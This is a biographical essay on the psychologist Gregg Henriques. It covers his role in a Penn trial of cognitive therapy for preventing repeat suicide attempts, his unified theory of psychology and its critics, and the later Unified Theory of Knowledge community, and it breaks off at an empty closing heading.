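# Gregg Henriques: clinical psychologist and creator of the Unified Theory of Knowledge

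## Education and the suicide-prevention trial at Penn

Gregg Henriques is an American clinical psychologist and a professor at James Madison University in Harrisonburg, Virginia, who has spent most of his career on a theory meant to unify psychology. He comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because of one part of that theory, the Tree of Knowledge System, which maps nature as matter, life, mind and culture, each arising from the one before. Henriques thinks digital systems and human culture are now forming a further layer. He calls this transition the fifth joint point, a name he used as a chapter title in *A New Unified Theory of Psychology* (2011).

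In his first research post, at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), Henriques helped test whether a short course of psychotherapy could keep people who had just attempted suicide from trying again.

### Training

According to James Madison University, Henriques earned a BS in psychology there, an MA in clinical-community psychology at the University of North Carolina-Charlotte, and a PhD in clinical psychology at the University of Vermont, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Penn under the psychiatrist Aaron Beck. The publisher's page for *A New Unified Theory of Psychology* dates the MA to 1996 and the PhD to 1999. During his master's degree, Henriques became interested in psychotherapy integration, which seeks to combine the rival schools of talk therapy, and began reading across all of them. He had the basic structure of the Tree of Knowledge System by the middle of 1997, before he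 arrived at Penn.

Clinical psychologists assess and treat mental disorders. They train in psychology rather than medicine and cannot prescribe drugs in most American states, so they work mainly through interviews, psychological tests and psychotherapy. A PhD in the field also includes research training, so a clinical psychologist may run a treatment trial as well as see patients. Henriques has done both, and James Madison University's *Gregg Henriques, Ph.D* records that he is licensed to practice in Virginia.

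Biographical notes differ on how long he stayed at Penn. His publisher gives four years, while other accounts mention only two, as a research assistant professor. The shorter figure probably covers only his faculty post. He finished his doctorate in 1999 and moved to James Madison in 2003, which leaves time for a fellowship of about two years before that post. The fellowship's length is inferred from the dates, but nothing in the accounts contradicts it.

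### Cognitive therapy

Beck, who died in 2021 at the age of 100, trained in psychoanalysis and then broke with it. He developed a treatment he called cognitive therapy. Psychiatric News' *Aaron Beck, M.D., Founder of CBT, Dies at 100* describes it as a standardized approach that concentrates on how thoughts give rise to feelings and influence behavior. The broader family of treatments that grew from it and from behavior therapy is called cognitive behavioral therapy, or CBT.

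The textbook chapter *CT for Depression* sets out the model behind the treatment. People hold core beliefs about themselves and the world, which prompt quick, automatic interpretations of situations. In depression these interpretations are negative, and they seem reasonable because they match the person's mood. Particular thoughts then lead to particular feelings and actions. People who think that nothing they do can solve their problems feel helpless and stop acting, while those who think their problems will never improve feel hopeless and look for escape, which can include suicide. Low mood in turn makes further negative thoughts more likely. A cognitive therapist tries to interrupt this cycle by helping the patient notice the thoughts and check them against the evidence.

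Beck also developed instruments to measure what the model describes. Two of them, the Beck Depression Inventory and the Beck Hopelessness Scale, are questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. Both are still widely used, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Death of Aaron T. Beck, MD* (2021), and both were used in the suicide-prevention trial.

Cognitive therapy for suicidal patients often starts with a narrative assessment, in which the patient tells the story of the attempt. Patient and therapist work out the sequence of events, thoughts, emotions and actions that led up to it, including anything that delayed it or made it less severe. The therapist then has a list of things to treat based on the patient's own crisis rather than a general account of depression.

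### The trial

Doctors cannot learn much about such a treatment by giving it to patients and watching what happens. People usually reach an emergency department when they are at their worst, and many would feel better some months later without special help. Patients who choose therapy may also differ from those who refuse it, for example in motivation or family support. A randomized controlled trial deals with both problems by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. With enough participants, the groups will be roughly alike at the start, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them is then probably due to the treatment or to luck, and statistics can estimate how large a difference luck alone would be likely to produce.

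Brown and colleagues (2005) reported the Penn trial in *Cognitive therapy for the prevention of suicide attempts*, published in JAMA. Between October 1999 and September 2002, the team approached 350 consecutive people, of whom 66 refused and 164 did not meet the entry criteria. The remaining 120 were adults whom a hospital emergency department had evaluated within 48 hours of a suicide attempt. The researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to ten sessions of cognitive therapy plus usual care, and 60 to usual care alone. The usual care was somewhat better than patients would normally receive, because the researchers kept track of participants in both groups and referred them to services. The team assessed participants at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 18 months.

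| Outcome | Cognitive therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People who made at least one further attempt | 13 (24.1%) | 23 (41.6%) |
| Estimated chance of no further attempt in 18 months | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Depression | Lower at 6, 12 and 18 months | |
| Hopelessness | Lower at 6 months only | |
| Suicidal thoughts | No significant difference at any assessment | |

The percentages in the first row are slightly higher than the raw counts give (13 out of 60 is 21.7%). They match the estimates in the second row, which come from the Kaplan-Meier method. This method accounts for people who dropped out of contact by counting each person only for as long as the researchers could follow them.

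The hazard ratio was 0.51, meaning that at any given point in the follow-up, people in the therapy group who had not yet made another attempt were doing so at about half the rate of those in the comparison group. Brown and colleagues summarized this as a 50% lower likelihood of a further attempt. Over the whole 18 months, the share of people who made one was about 42% lower in the therapy group. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, or roughly one person spared a further attempt for every six who received the therapy, which is a large effect for ten sessions of treatment.

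The result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.26 to 0.997, so the data were compatible with a reduction of about three-quarters and also with almost none. The P value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more person in the therapy group had made a repeat attempt, the P value would probably have exceeded that threshold, since a simple comparison of 14 out of 60 with 23 out of 60 gives a P value of about 0.075. The finding may still be right, but a result this close to the threshold needs support from other trials.

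The secondary results fit Beck's model only in part. Depression was lower in the therapy group from six months onward, as the model would predict. Hopelessness, which the model places directly on the path to suicide, differed significantly at only one of five assessments (P = 0.045), which could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. Suicidal thoughts did not differ between the groups. The therapy seems to have made people less likely to act on such thoughts without making the thoughts less common. This may be partly because the researchers recorded suicidal thinking only as present or absent, which would miss thoughts that weakened but persisted. However, other treatments have also often reduced either suicidal thoughts or attempts but not both, and some theories of suicide hold that different factors drive the two.

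### What the trial left open

Brown and colleagues counted suicide attempts, not deaths. Even among people who have recently attempted suicide, death by suicide is too rare for a trial of 120 people to show whether a treatment prevents it. The trial also could not show which part of the therapy mattered. The comparison group did not have ten sessions with someone else, so some of the benefit may have come from regular contact with an attentive professional rather than from anything specific to cognitive therapy.

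Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, told family doctors in 2006 that the study strengthened the case for suicide prevention but had limited use in primary care. Most at-risk patients there have not attempted suicide but have a psychiatric illness, a problem with alcohol or drugs, or a gun in the home, and only a small proportion of people with these risk factors ever make an attempt. Wellbery added that no study had shown that screening for these risk factors prevents suicide. In 2019 the review *One Size Does Not Fit All* still listed replication as a next step, both in ordinary community clinics and with people who have severe suicidal thoughts but have not made an attempt.

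Trials in other settings followed. Rudd and colleagues (2015), in *Brief Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Effects on Post-Treatment Suicide Attempts in a Military Sample*, randomized 152 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, who had attempted suicide or had thought about it with intent to die. Half received brief CBT in addition to their usual treatment. Janssen, Mérelle and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment and Suicide Attempts*, pooled this trial, the Penn trial and 21 others, with 3,262 participants in all. The risk of a suicide attempt was about a quarter lower among people who received CBT than among those in the comparison groups (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93).

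The benefit came from the 14 trials whose therapy included a narrative assessment, the Penn trial among them. In those trials, risk fell by about a third (relative risk 0.68, interval 0.56 to 0.81). The pooled estimate for the nine trials without a narrative assessment showed no benefit (1.17, interval 0.63 to 2.20). The two groups of trials differed in other ways, so telling the story of the crisis may not be what reduced the risk. Participants in the trials without a narrative assessment were much younger, 18 on average against 27, and only about 5% of them made an attempt, against 16%, so there were fewer attempts for treatment to prevent. Janssen and colleagues point out that none of the trials was designed to isolate the effect of the narrative assessment, and they call for direct comparisons of the same therapy with and without it.

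The main finding from Penn has held up, though the effect is smaller. Across the 14 similar trials, the reduction was about a third, compared with 42% in the original. Effects often shrink like this when a small first trial is followed by more evidence.

### Henriques's part in it

Accounts of Henriques's career can blur the distinct roles that he, Beck and Gregory Brown had in the Penn trial. Beck had created the therapy and the scales, and was the paper's last author. Brown was the first author and the contact for correspondence, and he directs the university's center for the prevention of suicide, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Gregory K. Brown, Ph.D*. Henriques was the third of six authors. In a review that the publisher of *A New Unified Theory of Psychology* reprints, the psychologist Dave Haaga calls him the trial's "project director", a title normally given to the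 person who runs a study from day to day.

Recruitment began in October 1999, the year Henriques finished his doctorate, so others had probably settled the design before he arrived. The last participants joined in September 2002 and reached their 18-month assessment around March 2004, after he had left for Virginia. He ran the trial for most of its duration, but the treatment was Beck's and Brown led the published analysis.

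Haaga notes that some of the book's arguments about combining the schools of psychotherapy start from a detailed analysis of things Henriques saw as project director that the JAMA paper left out. The person running a trial sees how differently the same ten sessions go from one patient to the next, which is lost when a report averages the results.

In his later clinical writing on suicide, Henriques moves away from the single-method treatment he had helped test. *The Many Reasons Why Not to Commit Suicide* (Henriques, 2023) describes his therapy with "Maggie", a first-year college student whose name and identity he disguised. She had been hospitalized for depression at 15, after a suicide attempt, and became suicidal again soon after starting college. Henriques treated her at a James Madison University clinic, drawing on the version of cognitive behavioral therapy developed by Judith Beck,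 Aaron Beck's daughter, as well as psychodynamic, interpersonal and emotion-focused approaches. In the scheme he uses there, people adapt to their circumstances through five psychological systems, and cognitive therapy mainly addresses the one through which they put their reasons into words. A case study of one client can illustrate this way of working, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the method itself made the difference, as the Penn trial could.

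## James Madison University and a unified theory of psychology

Henriques's habit of mixing methods began with a problem he encountered as a master's student in the 1990s. Each school of psychotherapy he read about had its own explanation of why people suffer. A behavior therapist looks at what a client's surroundings reward, a psychodynamic therapist at motives the client cannot admit, and a cognitive therapist at the client's thoughts. Combining the treatments requires knowing how these explanations fit together, but psychology had no shared account of the mind that could show this.

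The publisher's page for *A New Unified Theory of Psychology* dates Henriques's main insight to late 1996, when he was reading social cognitive theory, evolutionary psychology and psychodynamic theory together. He proposed that human self-consciousness evolved because people who can talk have to give reasons for what they do, an idea he called the Justification Hypothesis and later justification systems theory. According to Haaga's review, the book develops the idea from Henriques's reflections on why he got home late for dinner one night in graduate school. The Tree of Knowledge System followed about six months after the 1996 insight.

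### The post at James Madison

Henriques published the first full outline of the theory in 2003, listing his Penn address, and joined the James Madison faculty the same year. He teaches in its "combined-integrated" doctoral program in clinical and school psychology. Most American doctoral programs for practicing psychologists prepare students for one specialty, usually clinical, counseling or school psychology. A combined-integrated program teaches two or more of them in one curriculum, so the same student learns, for example, to treat depression and to assess a child struggling in class.

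Henriques became the program's director in 2005, according to James Madison University, and still held the post when his first book came out in 2011. A newer university profile lists him as a full professor but not as director. The job suited his theory because a program that combines specialties needs an account of what they have in common. In 2004, he and Robert Sternberg, a former president of the American Psychological Association, published a paper on what a unified profession would mean for such programs.

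### Four joint points

In *The Tree of Knowledge System and the Theoretical Unification of Psychology*, Henriques took biology as his model. In the 1940s, biologists combined natural selection with genetics in the modern synthesis, which gave botanists, biochemists and ecologists a common framework. Other psychologists had tried to create such a framework for their own field, but Henriques thought their theories were not general enough to define mind or explain where psychology stops and biology or social science starts. He therefore began with the whole of nature and looked for psychology's place in it.

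In his account, the universe began as pure energy, and matter came out of it at the Big Bang. He calls this transition and the later ones to life, mind and culture "joint points", and pairs each with a theory meant to explain it.

| Joint point | Theory that explains it | New way of processing information |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to matter | The Big Bang | None |
| Matter to life | Natural selection acting on genes | Genes |
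| Life to mind | Behavioral investment theory | Nervous systems |
| Mind to culture | Justification systems theory | Language |

Physicists and biologists supplied the first two theories, which are well established. The other two are Henriques's own proposals.

*The Tree of Knowledge System* (Henriques, Michalski and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the last column and explains why only some increases in complexity open a new layer. A ball bounces because of the forces acting on it at that moment. A living cell also takes in signals, processes them using information inherited in its genes, changes what it does in response, and communicates with other cells that use the same code. A nervous system does this for a whole animal. Animals with simple nerve nets, similar to jellyfish, appeared about 650 million years ago, and animals with brains about 100 million years later. Language does the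 same between people, who can pass on what they have learned without others having to repeat the experience.

Molecules have properties that atoms lack, and plants have properties that single cells lack. Henriques and colleagues call these cases weak emergence because they involve no new kind of information processing. They reserve strong emergence for steps that begin a new layer. An oak tree therefore belongs to life, while a nematode worm, which has a very simple brain, belongs to mind.

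This pattern is less regular than in the original version. In 2003 Henriques gave each of the four layers a form of computation, with "quantum" for matter, and warned that key definitions would collapse if the parallels between the layers proved wrong. By 2019 he and his co-authors held that inanimate objects do not process information. Only three cases now support the rule that a new layer needs a new information system, and all were known before he stated it. They are little evidence for predicting another layer, as he does with the fifth joint point.

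### Behavioral investment theory

To explain how mind arose from life, Henriques turned to B. F. Skinner, the behaviorist who showed how consequences shape what animals do. For example, an action becomes more frequent if it brings food and dies out if it brings nothing. Skinner saw that this resembles natural selection, with behaviors competing within one lifetime instead of organisms competing across generations. But he thought psychologists didn't need to describe the nervous system as processing information, the idea on which cognitive scientists built their field.

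Henriques thinks behaviorists and cognitive scientists have been studying the same thing. Cognitive scientists often say that the mind is what the brain does. He argues that what the brain does is coordinate the movements of the whole animal, and that Skinner measured those movements. In his view, behaviorists describe this process from outside the animal and neuroscientists describe it from inside.

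Behavioral investment theory has four postulates:

- The nervous system evolved to coordinate the behavior of the animal as a whole.
- Genes spread if they built nervous systems that spent energy in ways that helped the animal, or its relatives, to survive and reproduce.
- During an animal's life, actions that lead to the kinds of situation that helped its ancestors are reinforced, and other actions fade.
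- What an animal does now therefore depends on both its evolutionary history and its own.

Henriques applies this to depression. An animal whose efforts keep failing should stop putting energy into them, and he regards depression as a shutdown of this kind. In people, the shutdown can lead to further losses, such as a job or a friendship, which deepen it. The pessimistic thoughts Beck described can keep the cycle going. A psychodynamic therapist might suggest that self-criticism, used to hold back anger, can do the same. If someone becomes severely depressed without any such loss or failure, Henriques would call it a disease, meaning that the mechanism has broken down. His account gives therapists a reason to use several methods with one patient, which Henriques had wanted as a student.

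Little in the theory is new, as Henriques partly acknowledges. He describes a model by the biologist Richard Dawkins as very similar to his own, "if not identical", and says his contribution was to find what existing theories agree on. In a review that the publisher of *A New Unified Theory of Psychology* reprints, the economist Herb Gintis equates behavioral investment theory with the rational choice model that economists and biologists already use. He still considers it the book's most important integrating idea, because psychologists had not applied that model consistently across their field.

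### Justification systems theory

Henriques drew on Sigmund Freud to explain the step from mind to culture. He thinks Freud was wrong about a great deal, including the death instinct, but right that the reasons people give for their behavior often hide other motives in systematic ways. His explanation is that language created a new problem for our ancestors. A chimpanzee can show that it is angry, but no other chimpanzee can ask it why. Once people could ask each other why, they needed answers, and an accurate answer could hurt the speaker if it revealed that they were lazy or had lied. People who could justify themselves well gained influence, and so tended to leave more descendants.

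If this is right, self-consciousness should work more to build a believable and favorable story, as a defense attorney does, than to record what happened. Henriques extends the idea to whole societies, describing laws, religions and political ideologies as shared systems of justification that tell people what is true and what they ought to do. He counts science as another such system, with accuracy as its main value.

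Henriques admitted that the argument up to this point was only "a good just-so story", meaning a plausible tale about evolution without hard evidence. He then turned to existing research for support:

- The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When he showed the instruction to walk only to the right half, patients got up. The left half, which controls most speech, had not seen the instruction, yet they gave a reason, such as going to get a drink.
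- People tend to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures.
- In a well-known experiment, people who had been paid $1 to tell someone that a boring task was fun later rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20 did. Henriques's reading is that $20 is an excuse for lying and $1 is not, so the people paid $1 changed their opinion instead.
- Adults reason better about what someone may or must not do than about abstract logic or statistics, and even three- and four-year-olds show the same difference.

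These findings fit the theory, but psychologists had made all of them before he proposed it, and each has other possible explanations. Denise Cummins, whose work he cites for the last finding, wrote that researchers had proposed many explanations for it. Henriques also notes that people with flattering views of themselves tend to have better mental health. The bias might therefore exist because it helps people persevere, whether or not anyone asks them for reasons.

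A decisive test of the theory would be hard to design. If people gave self-serving explanations only when they had an audience, that would support the theory. But if they also gave them when alone, Henriques could reply that they were justifying themselves to themselves, which he also counts as justification.

### A missed meeting

Suppose an employee skips a meeting and tells her manager that her train was late. The train was five minutes late, but she had also been dreading the manager's questions about an unfinished report.

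Henriques would describe this event at every layer. At the layer of matter, her body has a mass and a temperature, and her voice is a pattern of pressure waves in the air. At the layer of life, her cells burn sugar and her heart speeds up. At the layer of mind, her nervous system has weighed the likely downsides of the meeting against the benefit of going, and she has stayed away, much as an animal avoids a place where something hurt it. At the layer of culture, she gives as her excuse the part of the truth that her workplace accepts as a reason, and her manager judges whether it is good enough. Each layer depends on those below it, since without oxygen her cells would fail and she could not give an excuse.

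The example also shows why the word "mind" causes confusion. Henriques and colleagues point out that people use it for thinking, feeling, self-awareness and sometimes visible actions. In his later work, Henriques separates three kinds of mindedness. Mind 1 is the activity of the nervous system and the behavior it guides, which here means weighing the drawbacks and staying away. Mind 2 is subjective experience, such as the sinking feeling when she thinks about the report. Mind 3 is self-conscious thought in words, including what she tells herself and what she tells her manager. A worm has the first, many animals probably also have the second, and only humans have all three. The distinction helps people avoid confusing different arguments about consciousness, but it does not explain why activity in a nervous system should feel like anything.

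### The critics and his replies

The *Journal of Clinical Psychology* devoted two special issues to the theory, in December 2004 and January 2005. In the lead article, *Psychology defined*, Henriques (2004) argued that psychologists have been working on two separate problems under one name: the behavior of animals in general, and the behavior of individual humans, which also involves culture. He proposed dividing the field accordingly. Edward Tolman, a leading behaviorist, had hinted at the same division in 1937, when he told the American Psychological Association that researchers could study nearly everything important in psychology by watching rats in a maze, except matters that "involve society and words".

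Several commentators doubted that psychology needed a definition. According to PsyBlog's *Unity*, Scott Lilienfeld argued that the term is inherently fuzzy, that biologists manage without a precise definition of life, and that a stricter definition of psychology would start turf wars with neighboring fields. Haaga asked what difference it makes whether useful work counts as psychology or something else. Dean reports in *Unity* that John Kihlstrom thought the study of mental life already unified the field and that its loose boundaries gave researchers room to explore. PsyBlog quotes a harsher criticism from Stephen Yanchar, who warned that unity would force psychology into a theoretical straitjacket.

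Henriques had partly anticipated this in 2003. He argued that researchers who disagree about what they are studying cannot settle their disputes with data, because they do not agree on which questions the data should answer. The argument fits the long quarrel between behaviorists and cognitive scientists, but it is less convincing for the field as a whole, since psychologists with very different views of the mind can still agree on whether a therapy reduces suicide attempts, as the Penn trial shows.

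Stam (2004), in *Unifying Psychology*, went further, arguing that unification mainly concerns how to organize a discipline, which matters to administrators and funders but does not advance knowledge, because sciences grow by solving particular problems. Even the modern synthesis, which Henriques took as his model, was primarily an answer to a scientific question about evolution, and it unified biology as a result. Henriques would have to show that his framework answers a comparable question. But Stam also observed that psychologists keep inventing new variables with little concern for how they relate to one another, and that shared statistical methods hide the deeper problems, which supports Henriques's view of what is wrong with the field, if not his proposed solution.

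Steven Hayes, who developed acceptance and commitment therapy, made the most practical objection. In *Taxonomy as a contexualist views it* (2004), he argued that a scientific analysis should help people predict and influence behavior, whereas Henriques aimed for coherence. Henriques had offered no data and no specific research proposals, so Hayes thought the scheme had no known value and gave clinicians little reason to adopt it.

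Stanovich (2004), in *Metarepresentation and the great cognitive divide*, accepted more of the theory but drew the line between humans and other animals at metarepresentation, which PsyBlog describes as thinking about thinking. He allowed that the need to justify oneself may have helped this ability develop. If children could reflect on their own thoughts well before they began to give reasons, justification would seem less likely to be the cause.

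In his reply, *Toward a useful mass movement*, Henriques (2005) argued that psychology contributes far less than it could to the world's most pressing problems because psychologists have no shared understanding of their subject and much of society holds unscientific views of human behavior. He called for a movement to transform the discipline and to clarify how science relates to law, health care, the arts and religion. This answers those who asked why anyone should bother with definitions, but it does not supply the evidence that Hayes wanted. It also makes the project look more like the reform of an institution, as Stam had described it.

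### The two books

*A New Unified Theory of Psychology* (2011) presents the theory as four connected pieces: the Tree of Knowledge System, behavioral investment theory, the Justification Hypothesis and the Influence Matrix, a model of how people handle their relationships and the emotions that come with them. Gintis criticized the Influence Matrix for leaving out game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The book also has chapters on defining psychology and on a unified psychotherapy.

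In *A New Synthesis for Solving the Problem of Psychology* (2022), Henriques asks why psychology became so fragmented. He had already named the field's failure to agree on a subject matter the "problem of psychology", and here he traces it to the scientific Enlightenment. The new physics described matter in motion very successfully, but it left no clear place for the mind and did not settle how scientific knowledge relates to what people know from their own experience and from their societies. Henriques calls this the Enlightenment Gap, and he thinks psychology inherited it because the field has to deal with matter, mind and society together.

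In the book, he proposes "mental behaviorism". He keeps the behaviorists' rule that science studies what can be observed from outside, but treats the behavior of animals with nervous systems as a distinct, mental kind of behavior. On this view, psychologists need not choose between studying mind and studying behavior. Private experience is still a difficulty for this approach, because an outside observer can only infer it.

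### Evidence and uptake

Most of the Tree of Knowledge System is a classification. Such a scheme can be more or less useful, but no experiment could show that nature has four layers rather than five or eight. Big History, a movement that tells the history of the universe as a single story, divides the same events into eight thresholds, none of which marks the appearance of animal minds. Henriques and colleagues recommend adding one because, they argue, animals with brains behave in a qualitatively different way from plants and fungi. That is a reasonable ground for drawing a line there, but it doesn't rule out other ways of dividing nature.

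The two theories at the upper joint points make claims about evolution that evidence could support or undermine, though so far the support comes mainly from findings that others made for other reasons. Henriques has also used the system in his own research on character and well-being, according to James Madison University, which lists a 2014 paper he wrote with two co-authors on a "Nested Model" of well-being. The model separates a person's own experience, their health and functioning, their surroundings, and the values of whoever is judging how well the person is doing. Researchers can measure several of these and check how they relate. The results would bear on the model more than on the Tree of Knowledge, since someone could accept the model and reject the Tree's four layers without contradiction.

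Other psychologists have taken the theory seriously without widely adopting it. In the special issues, Gilbert's *A much needed macro level view* (2004) welcomed the attempt at integration, and Calhoun's *The unification of psychology* (2004) called it a noble quest that might do some good even if it failed. According to PsyBlog, two articles in the second issue supported behavioral investment theory and three supported the Justification Hypothesis. David Geary, who had independently developed a similar theory about the motive to control one's surroundings, wrote one of the articles supporting behavioral investment theory. Leigh Shaffer and Steven Quackenbush each wrote one supporting the Justification Hypothesis. Shaffer applied the hypothesis to religion in 2008, and Quackenbush became a co-author of the 2019 paper.

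Jeremy Dean, the psychologist behind PsyBlog, chose "Psychology defined" as the most inspiring recent study in *Psychology defined and unified* (2006), written for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. But in PsyBlog's *Reflecting on Unity*, he remarked that the subject attracts little interest because it is everyone's problem and no one's in particular. A researcher who studies memory or prejudice can have a successful career without defining psychology.

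The books have drawn strong praise. Eric Charles, reviewing the first in *PsycCRITIQUES* in 2012, said he would use it for a graduate introduction to psychology. The second book's publisher prints an endorsement in which the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls Henriques "a modern Aristotle." Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the field. Better evidence of the theory's adoption would be experiments other researchers designed because of it, or training programs elsewhere that teach psychology according to its divisions.

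## From academic theory to public project

Few psychologists took up the theory, but Henriques found a more willing audience outside universities and started writing for that audience in 2011. By 2020 his theory of psychology had become part of a much larger system, the Unified Theory of Knowledge (UTOK), and a small community met regularly to discuss it.

### Eight ideas and a garden

Between 2011 and 2016 Henriques worked mainly on psychotherapy. According to the TOK Society, the group that formed around his ideas, this work produced four more pieces:

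- Character Adaptation Systems Theory describes the five psychological systems through which people adapt to their circumstances.
- The Wheel of Development covers what makes up a person's character, including their personality traits.
- The Nested Model sets out the parts of well-being.
- CALM-MO is a way for people to watch their own distress with curiosity and acceptance instead of fighting it.

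In 2016 he joined these to the four ideas in his 2011 book and named the result UTUA, short for "unified theory" and "unified approach". That year he also attended a conference that, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 273*, brought together social scientists, educators and activists to discuss how people could develop a "globally sustainable self". Henriques thought the closing panel broke down because the speakers lacked a shared framework for building on one another's answers. He left with the idea of planting UTUA like a seed and growing trees from it, and began to picture the whole system as a garden.

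A Tree of Life stands in the middle, with the eight ideas growing on it as apples. Two bees represent theoretical and practical wisdom. A dragon chained in a cave represents what people refuse to face in themselves. The cave represents depression, and the chain represents a vicious circle in which frightened people avoid things, blame others or try to take control, which often leaves them more anxious or trapped. An "elephant sun god" represents the values that might lead them out.

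Henriques imagined building a kindergarten in a real garden. Small children would throw a stone or weigh it in water, and in later grades they would learn about the particles it is made of. The idea has not been tested as a curriculum. The TOK Society calls the garden "sincerely ironic", and Henriques talks about it in a similar way, seriously but aware that it looks strange. He gave his system its present name, the Unified Theory of Knowledge, in 2020.

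### The iQuad Coin

UTOK sorts knowledge into three kinds. A person knows the taste of their coffee from their own experience, the laws and customs of their country from other people, and the weight of a hydrogen atom from science. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how one world could be known in three such different ways. Henriques opens his 2024 book with that puzzle, as the writer Jonathan Rowson notes in an essay in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Gregg Henriques’s Threefold-Based Metapsychology*. In UTOK, the Tree of Knowledge covers scientific knowledge, the garden covers what people share through culture, and the iQuad Coin covers what each person knows from their own experience.

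The coin represents the particular person's point of view, which Henriques thinks science leaves out. Since Galileo and Newton, physicists have made progress by setting aside whatever depends on the observer, such as how warm a room feels, and keeping what anyone can measure, such as its temperature. The resulting description of the world is like a street map without a "you are here" mark. This matters to therapists because the average result of a trial does not explain why one patient became suicidal in a particular week.

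Henriques also gives the coin a mathematical design. Mathematicians write *i* for the square root of −1 and call it imaginary because no "real" number gives −1 when multiplied by itself. Multiplying by *i* is like making a quarter turn around a circle. Four turns from 1 pass through *i*, −1 and −*i* and return to 1, so *i* to the fourth power is 1. The coin's name refers to this. In September 2021 Henriques took the philosopher Bruce Alderman through the design on his podcast, UTOKing with Gregg. One part links the circle to what is real and what is imaginary in a person's experience. Another connects UTOK to the four perspectives used by Ken Wilber, who has built a large unifying system of his own.

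### The outlets

Henriques began *Theory of Knowledge*, his blog on the Psychology Today website, in 2011. Other members of his circle also post there. A typical post, from January 2024, argues for speaking of layers of mindedness instead of "the mind".

The Theory of Knowledge Society began as an email list in late 2017. It held its first conference in April 2018 and a second in 2019, and added weekly meetings in 2020. Its website publishes essays by members. In one, Joseph Michalski, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on the Tree of Knowledge, uses the system to ask who we are, where we came from and where we should go. Henriques has a personal page on Medium and a separate publication there for UTOK.

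Henriques's podcast, UTOKing with Gregg, started with an introduction on April 14, 2021, and the first guest, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, appeared the next day. Henriques recorded 30 numbered episodes in under six months and then slowed down. By February 24, 2025, the podcast had 87 episodes and about 15,100 downloads on its host site, or roughly 170 per episode. That is a small audience, though the figure may not include people who watched on YouTube.

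In a typical episode, from July 2024, Henriques and the philosopher Matt Segall discuss *The Blind Spot*, a book about why science cannot ignore human experience. Henriques argues that the tree and the coin together could connect science with the individual. In a less typical episode, from February 2025, he recommends Zendo, a brain-stimulation device meant to help people meditate, and offers listeners a discount code. He says he has felt calmer and more focused since he began using it in early December, but this is one user's experience, with no comparison group.

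The podcast's episode notes link to Medium but not to a Substack newsletter of his own, so his Substack probably came later.

### The people

Henriques's guests include psychotherapists, academics, life coaches and entrepreneurs. Many belong to a loose network of writers and podcasters who call themselves "metamodern", by which they roughly mean that they want to recover shared meaning without giving up the doubts that postmodern critics raised. Members of the community talk on an online platform and attend conferences. The April 2024 conference was about the unity of knowledge and included a session on UTOK and art, and the April 2025 one was about consciousness.

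They also criticize his work. COHERE+'s *UTIK...UTIK...UTOK !*, a friendly profile that compares Henriques to a Renaissance alchemist, reports that a focus group gave him feedback on his symbols and wording at a retreat in Vermont in 2022. The profile presents his willingness to listen as a strength.

Several participants have large theories of their own and borrow from UTOK selectively. The philosopher Brendan Graham Dempsey based a 2024 book on the Tree of Knowledge. It describes cosmic history as a learning process that is genetic in life, cognitive in minds and symbolic in culture. Psychologists rarely built on Henriques's work in this way. But Dempsey also published Henriques's 2024 book, so his use of the theory is weak evidence of how it fares among people who don't already know Henriques.

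Segall made a more basic criticism at the 2025 conference, in a talk available as Footnotes2Plato's *An Anthropocosmic Approach to the Nature of Consciousness* (2025). He praised UTOK for its fine distinctions but warned against imposing joint points on what he considers a continuum. One of his examples came from the astrobiologist Bruce Damer, who studies how chemicals might have gone through a kind of selection before cells existed, as volcanic pools dried out and refilled. The other was fungal networks, which grow through soil and exchange nutrients with the plants they reach. They balance exploration that uses few resources against a reliable return of nutrients, and add loops only where these shorten the route to plants they might connect with.

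The pools are only a small problem for UTOK, because a gradual change can still end in something very different, as the change from night to day does. The fungi are a harder case, because Henriques puts them in the layer of life and reserves mind for animals. He could answer that fungi have no nervous system, but if they can compare options without one, he needs to explain why the nervous system marks the start of a new layer when other ways of comparing options do not.

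### Work with John Vervaeke

Vervaeke has been Henriques's closest intellectual partner outside psychotherapy. He directs the University of Toronto's Consciousness and Wisdom Studies Laboratory, according to the forum post *Vervaeke Henriques Transcendent Naturalism*. He is widely known for his online lectures on what he calls the meaning crisis. The two have made several video series together. In one, *Untangling the Worldknot of Consciousness*, Henriques uses UTOK to separate the different meanings of "mental", and Vervaeke presents his own account of what consciousness does.

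According to Henriques's behavioral investment theory, animals spend energy where they expect a return. But an animal faces far more sights, sounds and possible actions than it can evaluate, so it first has to pick out the few that matter. Vervaeke calls this relevance realization, and Henriques now treats it as the mental process that makes investment possible.

They call their shared philosophy extended naturalism. It stays within the natural world but aims to give subjective experience a proper place there. In *Understanding Consciousness*, Henriques argues that physics and the traditional philosophy of mind have both failed to explain this experience. The two have also written a joint article, *The Core of Extended Naturalism*, which Visser reviewed with ChatGPT's help in *Extended Naturalism and the Quest for a New Worldview*. In December 2024 the two were still writing their book, including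 a chapter on emergence.

### The 2024 book

Henriques decided to write *UTOK: The Unified Theory of Knowledge* after attending a conference on CosmoErotic Humanism, another recent attempt at a complete worldview. Its supporters had set it out in a book, and he realized that he had nothing similar to give people who asked what UTOK was. His ideas were spread over two academic books, a blog and many hours of video, and the 2022 book had cost more than $100. The new book, published by Sky Meadow Press at $19.99, is fairly short and covers everything from the Tree of Knowledge to the elephant sun god.

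Henriques thinks that environmental damage, digital technology, a loss of meaning and poor mental health are reaching a critical point together, and that schools do not give people a framework for understanding these problems. He offers UTOK as one such framework and expects others to offer theirs.

### Jim Rutt's objections

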